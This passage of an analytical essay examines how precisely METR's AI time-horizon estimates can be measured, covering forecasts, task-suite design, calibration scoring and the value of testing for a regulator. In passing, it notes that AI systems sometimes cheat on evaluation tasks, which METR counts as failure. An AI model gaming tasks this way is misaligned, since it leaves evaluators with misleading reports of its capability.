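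This calculation uses only two points per month, and the 80% horizons are far below the range of the data, so they depend heavily on the slope. (The October figure matches Naam's 16 minutes, but his includes an adjustment.) The mix of tasks may also have changed. If researchers come to trust agents more and give them harder tasks of the same length, the measured rate of improvement will be too low.

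OpenAI's success rates also vary by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished systems. A forecast of when AI will speed up research can use an average over such tasks, but a forecast of full automation depends on the tasks AI systems do worst.

Judgement may be one of these weak points. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's November results included tasks that are hard to score automatically. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

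These results show a gap in the level but don't measure growth. When every attempt fails, the results put no lower limit on the horizon, just as a perfect record puts no upper limit on it, so useful designs could be one doubling away or ten. To estimate a growth rate, METR would need to repeat the tests on later systems and record some successes.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether AI systems improved at a different rate on "messier" tasks, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment. The systems did worse on these than on other tasks of the same length but improved at a similar rate, which points to a gap in their level of performance. Witkin argues that METR's benchmark gives almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. The similar trends count against so strong a conclusion, but all of these tasks were scored automatically, so they don't show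 how fast judgement is improving. Judgement may improve more slowly because, as Newsroom America points out, reinforcement learning is harder to use when nobody can quickly check whether an answer is right.

The forecast date depends heavily on whether the judgement horizon is shorter than the coding horizon or grows more slowly. Suppose full automation of research requires a 125-year horizon in both coding and judgement, and the coding horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every 4 months. If the judgement horizon starts 33 times shorter but grows at the same rate, automation comes 20 months later than a forecast based on coding alone. If it starts at the same 12 hours but doubles every 8 months, automation comes 57 months later.

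### Forecasts compared with outcomes

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. METR's interval for Opus 4.6, published a few weeks later, contained this whole range, so it couldn't show that the forecast was wrong. But of METR's 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. With ten months of progress left, Cotra judged her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

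Faisal reports a time horizon of one working week, about 40 hours, for November. That is at the 80th percentile of her original forecast and well below her revised guess. At 3.6 months per doubling, her original median was less than three months of progress too low and her revised guess was almost five months too high, with about six weeks of the year left. METR had also changed its tasks by then, so the 40-hour figure doesn't measure quite what she had forecast.

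The outcome is noisy too. If its standard error is as large as Opus 4.6's, about 0.95 doublings, a forecast that matched the true horizon exactly would still miss the published figure by a factor of 1.7 or more, the gap between 24 and 40 hours, about 44% of the time. One such result can't show whether Cotra's original median was too low. It is somewhat stronger evidence against 100 hours, which is 1.3 doublings from 40 hours.

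Forecasts of how much AI would speed up research have mostly been too low. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team didn't expect substantial acceleration. METR estimated the speed-up at about 2 times, though it said a value as low as 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range, would not surprise it. Zvi reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster at AI Futures, had given only about a 4% chance to acceleration like that observed.

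*AI 2027* was too optimistic about task horizons but not about the speed-up from AI. By Naam's account, it predicted that systems would by now handle tasks of several months. The reported horizon is a working week, so even a forecast of one month would be 2.1 doublings, or about seven months, too early. Yet Lifland and colleagues find that the speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario. Some of this discrepancy may come from comparing different systems. The working week applies to public systems such as GPT-6 Astra, while METR's estimate of the speed-up includes three systems that Anthropic had not released.

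## What can be done when a measurement is uninformative?

When an interval is too wide to be useful, the remedy depends on which error made it wide. The table lists the main errors in a time horizon estimate.

| Source of error | What reduces it | What leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in individual runs | More runs of each task | Timing more people |
| Choice of tasks | More unrelated tasks | More runs of the same tasks |
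| Wrong human times | Timing more people on each task | More tasks with guessed times |
| Wrong success curve | More tasks near the horizon, or a comparison of several curves | A bootstrap with the same curve |
| Broken tasks and cheating | Checking the tasks and the records of runs | A larger sample of the same quality |

### Tasks or runs

On tasks close to its time horizon, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose that it has a 50% chance on each of the mixed tasks. The variance between tasks, D, is then 1/6, and the average variance between runs, P, is 1/12. METR runs each task six times, so the variance of the average success rate on n such tasks is

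(1/6 + 1/72)/n ≈ 0.18/n.

Even unlimited runs would reduce the standard error by only another 4%, while doubling the number of tasks would reduce it by 29%.

New tasks cost much more than new runs, however. If making a task costs c and running it once costs r, a tester with a fixed budget gets the smallest variance with

runs per task = √(Pc/(Dr)).

Here P/D is 1/2, so six runs per task is the best choice if making a new task costs as much as 72 runs. If ten AI systems will attempt every task, the cost of making it is divided among ten evaluations, so six runs per task for each system is the best choice if making a task costs as much as 720 runs.

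Extra runs are more useful for comparing two systems on the same tasks, because pairing already removes much of the variance between tasks. A tester can also try to learn more from each run. Wang points out that an AI system may work for a long time on a hard problem and produce only one bit of information, a pass or a failure. Human interviewers learn more from a few hard problems because they look at how the candidate solved them. METR could keep more information by using the graded scores available for some of its tasks instead of converting them to passes and failures, but it would then need to relate partial scores to human time.

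The length of the new tasks also matters, because tasks near a system's 50% point provide the most information about its horizon. Their value falls quickly as systems improve. If horizons double every four months and the slope of the success curve is 1, a task at the 50% point of today's best system will provide 40% as much information about the best system a year from now, and 6% as much about the best system two years from now. Testers therefore have to make tasks that are too hard for current systems.

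Tasks of a single length aren't enough to estimate how steep the curve is. The most efficient two-length design for estimating the slope and the horizon together uses tasks on which the system succeeds about 82% and 18% of the time. For a horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 1, the two lengths are about 26 minutes and 9.4 hours.

### METR's enlarged suites

METR first enlarged its task suite in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which more than doubled the number of tasks of 8 hours or more. If the new tasks had improved the estimates for all systems equally, having 34% more tasks would have narrowed every interval by about 14%. The actual changes in width, calculated from METR's limits, differed greatly between systems.

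| AI system | Width on original suite | Width on enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.5 doublings | 2.1 doublings |
| GPT-5 | 2.0 doublings | 2.0 doublings |
| o3 | 1.8 doublings | 1.4 doublings |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7 doublings | 1.7 doublings |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 2.0 doublings | 2.2 doublings |

The interval narrowed by far the most for Opus 4.5, which had been closest to the top of the original suite. But METR had timed people successfully on 6 of the 14 long tasks in the original suite and only 5 of the 31 in the enlarged one. Enlarging the suite reduced the error from the choice of tasks, but it made the results for strong systems depend more on guessed human times. The narrower interval doesn't include the error in those guesses.

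METR also re-estimated only 14 of the 33 systems it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some would have needed major changes to METR's software. A developer that withdraws an old system can therefore prevent a full comparison of two suites.

METR was already looking for longer tasks in February, and its November update included some. Newsroom America describes them as "estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite", and reports that others are more open-ended. If METR estimated these times without timing people, the new tasks have the same problem as the January suite. Faisal cites a horizon of about a working week for systems such as GPT-6 Astra but gives no interval, so the figure doesn't show whether the longer tasks narrowed the uncertainty at the frontier. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' report on the update describes AI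 capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

By a rough calculation, a precise estimate of a long horizon would take years of work. Suppose METR wants an interval of 20 to 80 hours around a 40-hour horizon. With one result per task and a known slope of 1, it would need about 32 unrelated tasks of roughly 40 hours each. If four people attempted each task to time it, they would work more than 5,000 hours in total, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. With a slope of 0.6, METR would need 89 tasks and about seven years of work.

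### The cost of measuring high reliability

A 99% horizon would be even harder to measure. In METR's note on the limitations of time horizons, Thomas Kwa estimates that it would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. A system with a true success rate of 99% fails three of 300 tasks on average, and the exact 95% interval for the failure rate after three failures is 0.2% to 2.9%. With 30 tasks, the same system would usually complete them all, and a system with a 95% success rate would also do so about one time in five.

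If each range covered one doubling of task length, 300 tasks per range from 1 minute to 8 hours would total about 2,700, roughly 12 times as many as in METR's January suite. The tasks would have to be diverse because a system that seems reliable on 300 similar tasks might fail on a kind the tester left out.

Measuring a 99% horizon would also require the share of faulty tasks or wrong labels to be far below 1%. If 2% of tasks were impossible, no system could score above 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every system would be zero. METR expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend to 50% and 80% horizons. That is a reasonable guess, but METR can't test it with its current tasks.

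### Pooling existing data

Testers can also combine results they already have. When they pool results across AI systems, the estimate for each system also uses data from the others, as with the single slope that improved METR's fits. Pooling across benchmarks lets a forecaster keep tracking progress after the strongest systems become too capable for a given benchmark to measure.

The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with item response theory. In a simple version of such a model,

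predicted score on a benchmark = σ(a(C − D)),

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (not the variance above) and a sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The fit estimates all three kinds of number together. If enough systems have taken both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their scores show how far apart the two difficulties are. An old system that took only the easy benchmark and a new one that took only the hard one can then go on the same scale. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the index can combine many benchmarks because it isn't tied to an outside measure such as human time, but this also makes it harder to interpret.

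Pooling benchmarks reduces only the errors that differ between them. Suppose ten benchmarks each measure capability with a standard error of 1 unit. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 0.32. If 30% of the error variance is common to all ten, the standard error of the average is 0.61, and averaging a thousand such benchmarks would only reduce it to 0.55.

The forum post *General capability* argues that such shared errors are likely, because people design benchmarks in response to the AI systems of the day. If so, the 2024 acceleration in both METR's horizons and Epoch AI's index could be an artefact of how people make benchmarks. This weakens the case for treating the index as an independent check, but it doesn't show that the acceleration was an artefact, since real acceleration would also appear in both.

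The post also compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 115 to 130. This affects claims about speed, such as METR's estimate, reported by The Indian Express, that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. If a point in the newer range represented only half as much improvement as a point in the older range, Anthropic's progress would have been roughly steady. The interval around the estimate doesn't account for this uncertainty about the scale. Stretching the scale unevenly could change the ratio of growth rates, though it wouldn't change how systems rank.

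### Lower bounds and several statistical models

If the data give no upper limit, a tester can still publish a lower one. Suppose a system passes 21 of 31 unrelated tasks that each take humans at least 8 hours. If its average success rate on such tasks were 50% or less, its chance of passing 21 or more would be below 4%. As long as success falls with task length, a rate above 50% on tasks of 8 hours or more means that the 50% horizon is longer than 8 hours. This argument doesn't assume a particular success curve, such as a logistic one, but it does need correct human completion times. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes the bound more cautious if the question is what a system is able to do.

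When the result depends on the choice of statistical model, the tester can publish the estimate from each one. METR's March note did this for Claude Opus 4.6. The eight 50% horizons in the earlier table, from four curves and two sets of tasks, range from 5.8 to 12 hours and have a geometric mean of 8.5 hours. If we give them equal weight, we can combine the two kinds of error with

total variance = average variance within each analysis + variance between analyses.

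Measured in doublings, METR's interval implies a variance of about 0.90 within an analysis, and the variance between the eight estimates is 0.13. Including the variance between estimates makes the interval only 7% wider. Averaging the estimates moves the centre much more, from 12 hours to 8.5. Weighting them equally is also a choice, since adding several near-copies of one curve would pull the average towards that curve.

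In forecasting, reporting results separately is usually more helpful than averaging them. Averaging the dates from Moss's growth curves, for example, would hide the disagreement that matters most.

Publishing the raw data lets other people test choices that the original analysts didn't consider. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks.

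### Checking intervals and forecasts against results

Intervals are *calibrated* if they contain the outcome at their stated rate, which is 95% of the time for 95% intervals. METR's enlarged suite allows a small check of its earlier intervals. Seven systems have published estimates on both suites, and for six of them the new estimate is inside the old 95% interval. The exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes is just below the old lower limit of 4.0. This is a fairly easy test because the suites share most of their tasks, so the estimates should agree more often than estimates from entirely new tasks would.

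Forecasters can get calibrated intervals by making them very wide, so a score should also reward precision. One suitable score penalizes each percentile by its distance from the outcome, multiplied by q if the outcome is above the forecaster's qth percentile and by 1 − q if it is below. The next table shows scores for Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 (the first row) and two invented forecasts with the same median of 24 hours, all against an outcome of 40 hours. Distances are in doublings, and a lower total is better.

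| 20th to 80th percentile | Total penalty |
|---|---|
| 15 to 40 hours | 0.65 |
| 22 to 26 hours | 1.04 |
| 2 to 300 hours | 1.81 |

One outcome can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. Twenty independent forecasts are still a noisy test, because a calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals will contain 16 of the 20 outcomes on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Forecasts about AI are rarely independent, because one change in the trend can make many of them wrong together.

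Forecasters should also say whether they are predicting the true horizon or the published one. Suppose someone's forecast of the true horizon has the same median and spread as Cotra's. If the published estimate has a standard error of 0.95 doublings, as it does for Opus 4.6, their range for the published figure should be about 11 to 50 hours.

### Whether to publish a poor estimate

The case for withholding a poor estimate is that readers will remember the number and forget the warning. Lee notes that people had to hover over the dot for Opus 4.6 on METR's chart to see how wide its interval was. This matters because so many people use the chart. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors studying it for signs of a slowdown and AI companies competing for the longest horizon. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the chart also helped build support for slowing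 AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders.

If METR publishes nothing, people will look for other evidence, which may be worse. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal system told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. METR estimated that the company's overall progress had only doubled in speed. A reader who mistook the employees' productivity gain for the company's overall speedup would overestimate the speedup by a factor of six.

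Withholding only the noisiest estimates would tend to remove the strongest systems from the record. Readers can also use a poor estimate sensibly. Cotra wrote that she did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, but she still treated it as evidence that her forecast was too low.

On balance, METR is right to publish, but the headline should be the interval or the lower bound, with the single best estimate in the details. METR's notice that figures above 16 hours are unreliable partly addresses this. A tester should choose the format before seeing the result, for example by deciding to publish only a lower bound whenever the interval's upper limit exceeds the length of the longest task. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to attach a stronger warning to surprising results than to expected ones.

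### Acting without an estimate

A decision may not need a precise estimate. Suppose a regulator can require safeguards that cost $10 million and would prevent an expected $100 million of harm if an AI system is dangerous. The safeguards are worthwhile if the probability that the system is dangerous is above 10%. If the regulator estimates that probability at 30%, it should require them, and the decision would be the same if the true figure were 20% or 60%.

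The regulator can use the same numbers to work out how much to pay for another test. Without one, it requires the safeguards, which cost $10 million. A perfect test would show that they are unnecessary 70% of the time, saving $7 million on average. Now suppose the test is sometimes wrong, but is equally accurate for dangerous and safe systems.

| Accuracy of test | Chance of danger after a reassuring result | Value of test |
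|---|---|---|
| 70% | 16% | Nothing |
| 80% | 9.7% | $0.2 million |
| 90% | 4.5% | $3.6 million |
| 100% | 0% | $7 million |

The test with 70% accuracy is worthless here because the regulator would require safeguards whatever the result. At 80% accuracy, a reassuring result lowers the risk to just below 10%, so the test saves very little after accounting for the dangerous systems it misses. A large improvement in a poor measurement can therefore have almost no value, even when a further improvement can have a lot.

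A test's value also depends on what people believed beforehand. A perfect test is worth the most, $9 million, when the prior probability is 10%, where the regulator has no reason to prefer either choice. At a prior of 1% it is worth only $0.9 million, because the regulator would rarely change its decision.

Testing takes time as well as money. METR's roughly 1,000 runs for a new system could in theory finish in about a day, but a full evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks and people have to review suspicious runs. If the regulator can lift the safeguards later, it can require them immediately and test afterwards. Releasing the system before testing it doesn't offer the same protection when the harm can't be reversed.

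Sometimes a different measurement would help more than a better estimate of the time horizon. Kwa notes that working out how much AI speeds up research requires records, such as screen recordings, of how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. He also mentions that METR plans to run randomised trials. A trial that compares work with and without AI would measure the speed-up directly, at least for the people and tasks involved, and would still work if AI systems passed every task in METR's suite.
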